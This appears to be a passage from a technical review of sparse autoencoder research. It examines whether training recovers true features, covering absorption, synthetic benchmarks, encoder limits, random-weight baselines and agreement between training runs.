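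The trapped solutions resemble hedging, in that the network spreads one missing target vector across the units for the others. With six units, the network had exactly enough to represent all six target vectors. But only five of the trained units lay close to a target, and each of those also had a component of about 0.31 along the sixth. The remaining unit pointed mostly away from that sixth vector.

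These results don't transfer directly to sparse autoencoders, because the networks they cover output a single number instead of a vector, take inputs that aren't sparse and have no decoder to learn. Extra width may also help an autoencoder avoid traps, but under an L1 penalty it creates room for combination latents too, so fewer traps won't necessarily improve recovery.

Results for dictionary learning are more favourable. Safran and Shamir cite work proving that it has no spurious local minima under suitable assumptions. The local-minimum theorems of Gribonval and Schnass are weaker because they don't rule out other minima away from the true dictionary. Dorrell's convex version removes spurious minima only at enormous widths, but it also gives a test for narrower dictionaries. If a locally optimal dictionary reconstructs every activation with an error of length at most λ/2, it is a global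 minimum, because adding enough dead latents would make the problem convex without changing the loss. A dictionary that fails the test would benefit from another latent, but it may still be the best one of its width.

Differences between training runs are weaker evidence that training gets stuck at a worse solution than they seem, because runs can differ without any of them being stuck. Twelve latents spaced around a circular feature can settle at any rotation with the same loss, and different dictionaries can meet the zero-loss condition for single-feature inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), however, attributes the disagreement between random starts to the many local optima of a nonconvex loss, though it also describes the overlap between runs as smaller than one might have expected.

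If runs end with different losses, at least one has stopped above the best loss, but runs with equal losses may all have reached equally bad local minima instead of a global minimum. For example, Safran and Shamir's three trapped runs with six units ended at the same solution, apart from the order of the units. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* reports nearly equal losses from 20 starts per setting, without resampling or an auxiliary loss, but this agreement is not enough to explain the diffuse solutions.

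### Is absorption a trap or an optimum?

Tang and colleagues explain absorption as a partial minimum. In their example, the parent concept "dog" covers four breeds. One latent responds only to border collies, and another responds to golden retrievers, huskies and German shepherds. Their theorem assumes an encoder with one latent for each parent concept, active for all of that concept's children. An encoder with one more latent can then give some child its own latent, while the parent's original latent responds only to the other children.

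The proof shortens the parent latent's encoder row until the child with the weakest response falls below an activation threshold. It then adds a row pointing at that child. This requires a positive threshold, because shortening a row never turns a positive response negative. The theorem shows that an encoder can produce the absorbed pattern, but not that training would stop there. Tang and colleagues rely on the theorem about partial minima for the claim about training.

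Their loss also penalizes a general dog latent. Suppose the four breeds have equal weights and a cosine of 0.8 with one another, and each activates one latent. If k breeds share a latent, the lowest possible error for that latent is 0.2(k − 1), so one latent for all four breeds has a loss of 0.6. Giving border collies their own latent (absorption) lowers the loss to 0.4, and giving every breed its own (full splitting) lowers it to zero. With only two latents, 0.4 is the lowest possible loss, so training that stops at the absorbed pattern has reached an optimal solution.

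The nested-pair calculation uses different data, in which the parent has its own direction and sometimes occurs without the child. Under an L1 penalty, the absorbing dictionary is a global minimum for these data. Tang and colleagues' approximate loss can't represent this case directly, because the child never occurs alone. We could instead treat the parent alone and the parent with its child as two separate features, so that each occurs alone. Zero loss with one active latent per input then requires a latent for each feature, which is again the absorbing dictionary.

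Among runs with the same width and penalty, those with lower losses should show less absorption if it is a suboptimal solution where training gets stuck, and more if it is the optimum. Another test is to start training at the true dictionary. Under an L1 penalty, the nested-pair calculation implies that training will move from there into absorption, following the downhill path that Chanin and colleagues found. If absorption is only a suboptimal solution, training should stay at the true dictionary, which would have a lower loss than the absorbing one. A TopK autoencoder that allows more active latents than it needs would not settle the question, because both dictionaries can reconstruct perfectly.

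In the toy experiments by Chanin and colleagues, absorbing a child feature lowers the loss when the child is strictly nested, meaning it never occurs without its parent. A child that sometimes occurred alone was also partially absorbed, although this does not lower the loss at the reported penalty weight. So the objective can explain absorption in strictly nested features, but when the nesting is imperfect, stopping short of the optimum can also produce absorption or make it worse.

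Chanin and colleagues report absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Absorption could be this consistent because it is optimal, but the small ReLU networks show that almost every run can also get stuck at a worse solution. To test a case like "short", researchers could take the trained autoencoder, remove the first-letter direction from the "short" latent, adjust the encoder so that the "starts with S" latent is active on that word, and resume training. If absorption is an optimum, the edit should raise the full loss, including the sparsity penalty, and further training should undo it. If the edit lowers the loss and persists, the original autoencoder had stopped at a worse solution.

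## Do trained autoencoders reach the solutions that the theory predicts?

With exact codes, an L1 objective favours an absorbing dictionary when features are strictly nested. When features are sparse and often occur alone, it favours the true directions. Researchers can check both predictions on synthetic data, where they know the features. In several recent experiments, trained autoencoders reached neither solution.

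### 256 features in 64 dimensions

The largest test is in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, by Alexis Plascencia. It addresses an open problem from MAIS, Lionel Levine's 2026 research agenda on superposition. According to the paper, the agenda includes a proof that absorption is optimal for two nested features with exact codes. The open problem, O43, is to determine how often trained autoencoders recover, merge or split known features as the amount of nesting, the sparsity penalty and the width change.

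Plascencia drew 256 random directions in 64 dimensions to serve as features and grouped them into 128 pairs. Except for the children in nested pairs, each feature is independently present on 1 in 32 inputs, with a strength between 1 and 2. A nested child occurs only with its parent, on 1 in 1,024 inputs. The fraction of pairs that are nested, γ, ranges from 0 to 1. An input has eight active features on average at γ = 0 and about four at γ = 1. Raising γ therefore makes features rarer as well as more dependent, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

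The autoencoders have a ReLU encoder, an L1 penalty and no decoder offset. Their loss is ½‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, so a given λ penalises strengths twice as heavily, relative to the error, as in the loss used so far. The full grid has 11 values of γ, five of λ from 0.0001 to 0.01, and widths of 128, 256 and 512. The problem defines the outcomes as follows:

- Recovery means that every true feature has its own latent with a cosine of at least 0.95.
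- A merge is an active latent within a distance of 0.05 of a combination of two features. Both features must have a weight of at least 0.1 in the combination, and the latent's cosine with each must be at most 0.9.
- A split means that two active latents each have a cosine of at least 0.95 with the same feature.

Each training run made 200,000 updates, and every update used all 262,144 training activations. This takes a lot of compute, so Plascencia covered ten of the 165 settings, with 20 random starts in each. None of the 200 runs recovered the dictionary, and none contained a merge. The table shows averages for six of the ten settings.

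| γ | λ | Width | Active features | Active latents | Median best cosine | Features with a cosine of 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 256 | 8.0 | 123 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 256 | 6.1 | 80 | 0.47 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 256 | 6.1 | 115 | 0.73 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 256 | 6.1 | 122 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 256 | 4.1 | 115 | 0.47 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 512 | 6.1 | 120 | 0.71 | 34 |

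The median best cosine is the cosine between a typical feature and its closest latent. Random directions would give about 0.34 at a width of 256, so training moved the latents towards the features. But across all 200 runs, only 215 of 51,200 features had a matching latent. Doubling the width helped more than any change in γ and produced the only splits, which occurred in five of 20 runs.

Reconstruction was nearly perfect in every setting, with an error below about 0.2% of the activations' squared length. However, the codes were 10 to 28 times as dense as the true ones, measured by the fraction of latents that were active. In every setting measured, more latents were active than the space has dimensions, though some may have been barely active, since the count includes any latent with a strength above 10⁻⁸. Plascencia calls this combination of good reconstruction, poorly aligned latents and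 dense codes a diffuse phase.

The strictness of the merge criterion doesn't explain why there were no merges. In these data, a nested parent is always at least half as strong as its child, so with exact codes the objective favours tilting the child's latent at least as far as v₂ + 0.5v₁. If the two directions are perpendicular, this latent has a cosine of 0.894 with the child, which just meets the criterion. If their cosine is above about 0.06, the same tilt would just miss it. Even then, many child features would have a best cosine near 0.9, and at γ = 1 almost none did.

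Plascencia tested longer training in only one setting (γ = 0.5, λ = 0.003, width 256), where doubling the number of updates made almost no difference, changing the median best cosine from 0.727 to 0.729. Ordinary training on random batches of 4,096 activations reached 0.739 in less than a third of the original number of updates and then levelled off. Plascencia used this method for the whole grid because it was about 64 times faster. None of those 3,300 runs produced a recovery or a merge, though a third of them had only 128 latents and could not have recovered all 256 features. In the best setting, an average of 4.6% of features had a matching latent.

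All these runs used the same 256 directions. The many random starts show that the result doesn't depend on where training begins, but other dictionaries might behave differently.

### Was recovery possible?

The failure contradicts none of the classical theorems. By the Welch bound, 256 directions in 64 dimensions have a coherence of at least 0.108, so the theorems guarantee unique codes for at most five active features. Random directions have a coherence of around 0.5, which reduces that limit to one.

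The data probably determine the features, at least without nesting. Any 64 of the random directions are linearly independent, so exact codes with up to 32 active features are unique. For eight active features out of 256, the compressed-sensing quantity s log(m/s) is about 28, well below the 64 dimensions. An exact search for sparse codes with the true dictionary should therefore usually succeed. Plascencia didn't run one on these data and lists the comparison as a next step.

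### What a one-layer encoder cannot compute

In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove that a one-layer encoder must fall short of the best codes even where compressed sensing allows exact recovery. This shortfall is the encoder gap. The theorem applies when there are more features than dimensions and an input can contain at least two features.

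Such an encoder can't return the correct strengths. Suppose that latent 1 always gives the exact strength of feature 1 when that feature is present. When feature 2 is also present, the latent's value must not change with the strength of feature 2, so its encoder direction must be perpendicular to g₂. The same holds for every other feature that can occur with feature 1. With more features than dimensions, the directions of these other features normally span the whole space, so only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them, and an encoder row of zeros can't detect feature 1. Offsets, thresholds and TopK don't remove the latent's dependence on the other features.

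*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) adds that the gap closes only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough. A gap measured in an experiment can therefore result from both the architecture's limits and poor training.

The theorem doesn't specify the size of the gap, but a rough calculation for Plascencia's data suggests that it is substantial. If each latent's encoder direction points along its own feature, the other active features add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.5, compared with a true strength between 1 and 2. If the encoder ignores values below 1, the latents for about 3% of the 248 absent features still activate, which produces about eight false activations per input, as many as there are active features.

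### A trap or a preferred solution?

Comparing losses can show whether training gets stuck at diffuse solutions when better ones exist. Without nesting, the true features' strengths sum to 12 on average, so the true dictionary with exact codes has a loss of about 12λ. If a trained autoencoder has a higher loss than the true dictionary with the best available encoder, training stopped short of the optimum. Plascencia plots the training loss for one setting but doesn't make this comparison.

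We can still estimate the loss of a dense solution. With two latents per coordinate, as in the earlier construction, 128 latents can exactly reconstruct every activation in 64 dimensions. Their strengths would sum to about 27 on these data, so the loss would be about 27λ. With exact codes, the true dictionary has a clearly lower loss.

The one-layer encoder removes this advantage. Even if it switched on exactly the right latents, the noise in their strengths would leave a squared error of about 2 (roughly a tenth of the activations' squared length), adding about 1 to the loss. The dense solution has a total loss of only 0.27 at λ = 0.01, the largest value in the grid. The sparse code would become competitive only at a λ of around 0.07.

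This estimate suggests that, given the encoder's limits, dense codes achieve a lower loss than sparse ones at these penalties. It doesn't prove that the wrong directions achieve a lower loss than the true ones, because the true decoder could also be paired with a dense code. But the main reason to expect the true directions to have the lowest loss is that they allow a sparse code, and that reason doesn't apply when the code is dense. A stronger penalty might not help, since the latents were further from the features at λ = 0.01 than at 0.003.

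Plascencia does not settle the cause, but lists the encoder, the number of features, the finite sample and the path of training as possibilities. As with absorption, starting a run at the true dictionary would help to show whether training gets stuck before reaching it or a different solution has a lower loss.

### Better encoders and exact sparse coding

O'Neill and colleagues compared encoders on a smaller synthetic dataset with 16 features in eight dimensions and exactly three active on each input. They scored the codes by pairing each latent with a true feature and averaging the absolute correlation between their strengths across pairs.

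In the most direct test, the encoders were trained to predict the true codes, so the result didn't depend on learning a dictionary. An encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than a one-layer encoder. Another test fixed the decoder at the true dictionary. The best method in that test started from the autoencoder's codes and improved them separately for each input by gradient descent.

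When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding, which optimises the code for every input, scored over 10% higher on the codes than the autoencoder. Sparse coding and the encoder with a hidden layer also learned dictionaries about 10% closer to the true one. A weak encoder can therefore worsen the dictionary as well as the codes, because training fits the decoder to those codes.

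Sparse coding's advantage was clearest where compressed sensing theory predicts that recovery is possible. The advantage was also larger in a test with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features.

But the comparison may overstate the benefit of sparse coding. O'Neill and colleagues drew the strengths from a normal distribution, so half were negative. Their sparse coding objective allows negative codes, but a ReLU latent can't be negative. Even a latent that tracked its feature's positive values perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.73 with the signed strengths. The encoder with a hidden layer is a fairer comparison if its outputs are also nonnegative. The main experiment also used only 1,024 training inputs.

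O'Neill and colleagues also trained autoencoders with 16,896 latents on layer 9 of GPT-2 small. Adding a hidden layer to the encoder lowered the normalised error from 0.061 to 0.055, while the average number of active latents fell from 36 to 31. An iterative sparse coding method used only about 19 latents, not counting negligible values, but had a higher error of 0.070. They suspect they hadn't optimised this method well enough.

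The latents from the encoder with a hidden layer were also easier to interpret, with a median automated score of 0.83 compared with about 0.6 for the other two. This counts against the idea that a stronger encoder must produce obscure latents. Bricken and colleagues also worried that such an encoder might extract features the network itself cannot access. The scores don't rule this out, because a latent can be interpretable even if the network doesn't use it.

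### TopK succeeds where others fail

An autoencoder can recover the directions despite an encoder gap. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues found that TopK with k = 20 recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features when all were equally common. BatchTopK recovered only three, where a match required a cosine similarity above 0.8, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none.

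The designs that failed still explained about 67% of the variance, but we can infer little about their dictionaries from this. By a rough calculation, 20 directions picked from 3,200 random ones could explain about 90% of any activation in 100 dimensions, if each pick is the best match for what the earlier picks left unexplained.

TopK's success is more surprising, because its encoder can't identify the active features reliably. Even if the encoder had the true directions, the noise on each latent would have a standard deviation of almost 0.5, while a typical feature has a strength of 1. Because so many features are absent, this noise would put absent features in roughly two thirds of the 20 places. Evidently training can find the right directions even when the codes are often wrong, perhaps because the errors partly average out over many inputs.

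Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit allows fewer alternative solutions, but they didn't test this. The shared threshold in BatchTopK and the learned thresholds in JumpReLU might also matter. Inputs with more active features produce more noise, so a fixed threshold lets through many false activations on those inputs and few on others. TopK keeps the same number of activations for every input.

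In a second version of the data, some features were active on 1 in 16 inputs and others on 1 in 316,000. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for more than half of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. The loss therefore penalizes an autoencoder only slightly for missing most of the features, and a low average reconstruction error is weak evidence that it has learned a particular rare one.

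### The Linear Representation Bench

Tang and colleagues built a much easier benchmark, the Linear Representation Bench, to test their theory. About ten of its 1,000 features are active on each input, and the features overlap little in their 768-dimensional space. The autoencoders have 16,000 latents, and a feature counts as recovered if its highest absolute cosine similarity with any latent is above 0.95.

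| Autoencoder | Features recovered | Average best cosine |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0% | 0.205 |
| JumpReLU | 0% | 0.237 |
| TopK | 84.9% | 0.983 |
| BatchTopK | 84.8% | 0.981 |
| Matryoshka | 83.7% | 0.982 |

The L1 result is close to chance, since the best of 16,000 random directions would have an absolute cosine of about 0.15 with a given feature. These scores compare the true features with encoder directions rather than dictionary directions, and the two can differ a lot, as happens in absorption. But the features here overlap so little that a good encoder direction should lie close to its feature, so the choice of score probably doesn't explain the failure.

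Allowing fewer active latents improved recovery. TopK recovered all of the features at k = 32, 93.9% at k = 64, and 86.7% at k = 128. Even 32 is about three times the number of active features, so k can be that much too large without harming recovery when there are plenty of dimensions.

Tang and colleagues also varied the probability that a feature occurs. They describe the values they tested as probabilities that a feature is inactive, but the results for 0.01 match those in the main experiment, where each feature is active with probability 0.01. The values must therefore be probabilities that a feature is active, which reverses the paper's interpretation of this experiment. TopK recovered 82.2% of features when about five were active on each input, and 98.8% when about 100 were.

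Less sparse data thus gave better recovery, contrary to what the classical theorems would suggest, probably because the number of active features came closer to k. The main TopK result is similar to the one for k = 128, so k was probably near that value throughout. Each feature also occurred about 10,000 times in the 100,000 training inputs, instead of 500, which may have helped.

### Why the experiments disagree

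The number of dimensions doesn't explain which experiments succeeded. The table divides s log(m/s), the quantity from compressed sensing, by the number of dimensions, and a lower ratio should mean easier recovery. The figures are for γ = 0 in Plascencia's data and for equally common features in *Sanity Checks*.

| Data | s log(m/s) divided by dimensions | Designs with a sparsity penalty | Designs that set the number of active latents |
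|---|---|---|---|
| Plascencia | 0.43 | L1: at most 4.6% | Not tested |
| *Sanity Checks* | 1.01 | JumpReLU: almost none | TopK: 99.9%; BatchTopK: 0.1% |
| Linear Representation Bench | 0.06 | L1 and JumpReLU: 0% | TopK and BatchTopK: 85% |

L1 autoencoders failed even on the easiest data, while TopK autoencoders succeeded on the hardest. This difference could come from how tightly training limits the number of active latents. L1 autoencoders can recover most features when the penalty keeps this number low, as they did in Bal's toy network, but Plascencia's activated more latents than there were dimensions at every penalty measured. Their failure is therefore evidence only about L1 training over that range of penalties.

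A strict limit on active latents per input isn't always necessary, because BatchTopK did as well as TopK on the Linear Representation Bench. The limit may matter more when the number of dimensions is barely sufficient, as in *Sanity Checks*. That study can't confirm this, because it varied the autoencoder design but not the number of dimensions.

Researchers have also reached opposite conclusions on the same benchmark. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka autoencoders recovered the features best on SynthSAEBench, but Korznikov and colleagues tested their own four designs on it and found TopK best and Matryoshka worst. The average best cosine was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka at k = 20, and 0.83 and 0.38 at k = 100.

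The benchmark was the same, so the reversal must come from differences in the autoencoders, their training or the scoring. A ranking from one set of runs is therefore weak evidence about a design in general. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's advantage to their simplified data, because the advantage disappeared on language-model activations.

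## How much of this appears in autoencoders trained on language models?

Since a language model's true features are unknown, researchers can't count how many an autoencoder has recovered. They can look for particular failures, such as absorption, which Chanin and colleagues found in every autoencoder they tested. They can also apply the usual evaluations to autoencoders that can't have learned the right directions, or to networks that have learned nothing, to check whether those evaluations detect failure. And they can repeat a training run and compare the dictionaries. These tests can provide evidence against recovery, but an autoencoder could pass all of them and still have the wrong features.

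### Autoencoders with random parts

The language-model half of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares ordinary autoencoders with three baselines in which some weights stay at or near random values:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random dictionary, and only the rest of the autoencoder learns.
- A soft-frozen decoder can change, but each column must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
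- A frozen encoder keeps its random encoder directions, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

Korznikov and colleagues trained all of these on Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents, and on Llama-3-8B, with 131,072. Besides explained variance, they used three tests of the latents. In the interpretability test, GPT-4o-mini describes a latent from the text that activates it most, then predicts from the description which of 100 new sequences activate it. Half of the sequences do, so guessing scores 0.5. In the probing test, a classifier tries to detect a concept, such as positive sentiment, from one latent. The editing test copies some latent strengths from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give its language as French. The editing score averages success at changing one attribute and at preserving the others.

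The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders with an L0 of 160, at layer 12 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama.

| Autoencoder | Gemma: explained variance | Gemma: probing | Gemma: editing | Llama: explained variance | Llama: probing | Llama: editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
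| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

In the interpretability test on Gemma, the soft-frozen autoencoder scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the baselines match trained autoencoders is true only loosely. They compare the trained autoencoder with whichever baseline does best on each test. On Gemma, the best baseline is the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for editing, and neither matches the trained autoencoder on both. Across all layers and designs, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each autoencoder had only three training runs, so a nonsignificant difference is weak evidence that two scores are equal.

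We can learn very little from the editing scores on Llama. An edit that does nothing fails to change the target but preserves everything else, so it scores about 0.5. One JumpReLU baseline on Llama failed completely, with an explained variance of zero and probing at chance, and still scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained JumpReLU autoencoder. Hardly any edits worked at this layer, whichever autoencoder produced them. The same is true of layer 19 of Gemma, where the trained autoencoders scored 0.51.

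Editing did work at layer 12 of Gemma, where the soft-frozen decoder matched the trained one. However, the soft-frozen decoder's dictionary is far from random. Each column must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which lets it tilt by up to 37 degrees. A column that tilts this far towards a feature perpendicular to its starting direction reaches a cosine of 0.6 with that feature. This is well below the usual recovery threshold of 0.9, but it is a large learned component. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a cosine of only 0.31 with such a feature, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68, and with completely frozen random columns it was about 0.56. Successful editing therefore seems to need some learning in the decoder, but much less than recovery does.

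The baselines with a frozen or soft-frozen decoder are also weaker controls for interpretability and probing than they look. Both tests depend on which inputs activate a latent. The encoder determines this, and in these baselines it learns freely. The frozen encoder is the better control, and it did worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7 for interpretability.

Reconstruction from random directions is less surprising given how many there are to choose from. By a rough calculation, the 160 directions closest to an arbitrary activation, out of 73,728 random ones in 2,304 dimensions, could explain about 40% of its squared length. The trained Gemma autoencoder did much better, explaining 85% of the variance compared with 57% for the frozen decoder.

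If a baseline that can't contain the true directions scores as well as a trained autoencoder, the score is no evidence that the autoencoder has recovered those directions. The autoencoder may still have recovered them, since good and bad dictionaries can both pass an easy test. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

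### Transformers with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder. They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models. One version used the weights from before training. For the others, they replaced each trained weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance, and either replaced or kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the model.

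A language model described each of 100 latents per autoencoder, then judged whether marked tokens in new text activated that latent. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random transformers. The gap was smaller for larger models.

As a control, the researchers gave a trained transformer a new random vector every time a token occurred, so even two occurrences of the same word had unrelated vectors. Interpretability scores fell to around chance, which shows that the procedure doesn't produce good scores for just any activations.

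The control also suggests why autoencoders do so well on random transformers. In a random transformer, a token always enters as the same vector, and each layer adds to this vector without erasing it. An autoencoder can therefore learn latents for individual tokens, as happened with the random transformer that Bricken and colleagues tested. Heap and colleagues found evidence of this when they measured how widely a latent's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread stayed low in random transformers but increased with depth in trained ones, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract features.

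Dictionary width may explain the effect of model size. The autoencoders had 64 latents per dimension, which gives 32,768 for the smallest model and 262,144 for the largest. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so only the wider dictionaries had enough latents for every token to have its own.

These latents need not be errors, because a random transformer's activations do contain token identity. Heap and colleagues conclude only that high scores don't prove that a latent reflects a learned computation. They state that autoencoders may still capture more from trained transformers than from random ones.

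Direct replies to the paper were mostly informal. A commenter summarised some of them in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, whose title alludes to a brain scan that appeared to show activity in a dead fish. According to the commenter, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted the results but thought that the automated interpretability procedure partly explained them. The commenter was not surprised that autoencoders learn features of the data instead of the model.

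### Agreement between training runs

If the data and the objective determine a dictionary, and training finds it, repeated runs should produce the same latents. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. They paired the latents of two autoencoders one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

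Two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents, trained on an MLP (feedforward) layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. Autoencoders with 131,072 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. In nine Pythia runs, about 35% of a typical run's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Chance agreement is negligible, because the closest of 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given latent. Wider dictionaries and larger k reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

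Other studies report better agreement between runs. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of latents in L1 autoencoders on GPT-2 small had a counterpart in another run. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) describes its training runs as robust across two seeds that changed both the data sample and the initial weights. Paulo and Belrose point out that these earlier autoencoders had fewer latents and used ReLU instead of TopK. In their own tests, autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK autoencoders, even at the same sparsity. Nelson and colleagues cite work by Song and colleagues (2025) that found TopK dictionaries stable too.

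Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the most detailed measurements. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent reappeared in other runs. A latent counted as reappearing if another run had a decoder direction whose cosine with its own was at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most latents reappeared either almost always or almost never. The table shows how this varied with the design.

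| Design | Active latents | Explained variance | Latents found in at least 95% of other runs | Latents found in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.88 | 72% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 9.8% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary for several values of k at once. In TopK autoencoders, raising k from 32 to 80 reduced the share of latents found in nearly every run from 62% to 50%.

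Whether latents are matched one-to-one or by nearest neighbour explains little of the difference between 42% and 75%. Gerasimov and colleagues got nearly the same set of matched latents when they repeated their matching with one-to-one pairs, and Paulo and Belrose got almost the same share with nearest neighbours. The two studies also differ in model, layer and width, and only Paulo and Belrose required the encoder directions to match.

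### Why runs disagree

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to local optima. More training reduces it but doesn't eliminate it. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of latents that almost never reappeared levelled off at about 8%.

They propose that many of these latents are different descriptions of the same part of activation space. The unstable latents of one run span much the same subspace as those of another, though the individual directions differ. This subspace has an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768, smaller than that of the subspace spanned by the stable latents.

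A synthetic test shows how this could happen. Gerasimov and colleagues generated activations from 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 confined to one plane. Across runs, TopK autoencoders recovered the 80 general features almost perfectly. Latents in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, though the runs found roughly the same plane. Many sets of directions can cover a plane about equally well, as with latents spaced around a circular feature. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this mechanism accounts for every unstable latent in a language model.

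In one experiment, dictionaries built from latents that many runs shared were trained further. Some latents moved to directions that were less common across runs, which suggests that the unusual directions can help reconstruction. An unstable latent is therefore not necessarily a sign of poor training.

### What agreement can establish

Agreement between runs shows that most latents, at least in GPT-2, are not slightly adjusted random directions, which rules out one pessimistic reading of the frozen baselines. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that training may only adjust a random dictionary slightly, because a JumpReLU autoencoder reached most of its final explained variance within the first 5% of training, while most decoder columns were still near their random starting directions. Suppose two runs move latents from unrelated starting directions towards the same feature, and each latent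 keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its start. The two latents would then have a cosine of only about 0.36 with each other, so latents that reappear with a cosine of 0.7 or more must have moved much further.

Agreement between runs also distinguishes trained from random transformers when interpretability scores don't. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, although many had high interpretability scores. Some of this instability could come from the autoencoders' width, however. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, too many for 16,384 latents to represent separately, so different runs may have learned different tokens or mixtures of them.

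Two runs that both recover every true feature must learn the same latents. If there were exactly as many true features as latents, two runs that shared only 42% of their latents couldn't both have recovered more than 71% of the features. But if there are more features than latents, two runs could learn only true features and still differ, because each has room for only some of them. Low agreement therefore shows that at least one of the dictionaries is incomplete or wrong, but not which latents, if any, are wrong.

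Latents from different training runs can agree closely and still be wrong, because the objective can favour the same wrong features every time. For example, several perfectly trained autoencoders could all learn the same absorption. If setting L0 too low favours mixed latents in language models, as it did on toy data, lowering k could make runs agree more while making their latents worse.

The ranking of designs points to the same problem. L1 autoencoders agree most across runs on GPT-2, but they recovered none of the features on the Linear Representation Bench, where TopK recovered 85%. These results come from different data, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they are a good reason not to use agreement as a substitute for recovery. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly warn that a latent's recurrence doesn't validate its meaning.

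Training runs can also produce similar latents because they started from the same initialization. The developers of Gemma Scope told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in the collection was initialized with the same random seed. This may partly explain similarities between latents at different layers of Gemma.

### Coherent latents and successful steering

Paulo and Belrose found that latents shared by more runs had better explanations on average, so the latents are not necessarily arbitrary. In the GPT-2 autoencoders, stable latents were 4.5 times as likely as unstable ones to have a perfect interpretability score. Descriptions of stable latents more often mentioned phrases, grammatical roles or groups of related meanings, while those of unstable latents more often mentioned word fragments.

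The unstable latents, which vary most between runs, also seem to matter less to the model's output. Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents at random and passed the resulting reconstruction to GPT-2. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one, because unstable latents are active less often. Removing the stable latents still did much more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions.

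But unstable latents can also have clear meanings. One of Paulo and Belrose's Pythia autoencoders had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with an explanation score of 0.865. Its closest match in the other run had a cosine of only about 0.1 with it and responded to fragments of words, so a researcher with only the second autoencoder would not have found a latent for these country names.

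A latent can also have a convincing description while missing many of the inputs it should respond to. Descriptions are based on inputs that activate the latent, and an absorbed latent may match its description perfectly on those. Its errors occur on inputs that should activate it but don't, such as "short" for a latent that represents words starting with S. A test that adds a few dozen random inactive sequences would seldom include enough of these exceptions to reveal the problem.

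The strongest evidence for learned latents is that changing them has the predicted effect. The trained Gemma autoencoder scored 0.72 on editing, well above the 0.5 for an edit that does nothing, so its latents allow some control over one attribute of a city without disturbing the others. Intervening on the "short" latent changed how well Gemma identified the word's first letter, which is similar evidence about a single direction.

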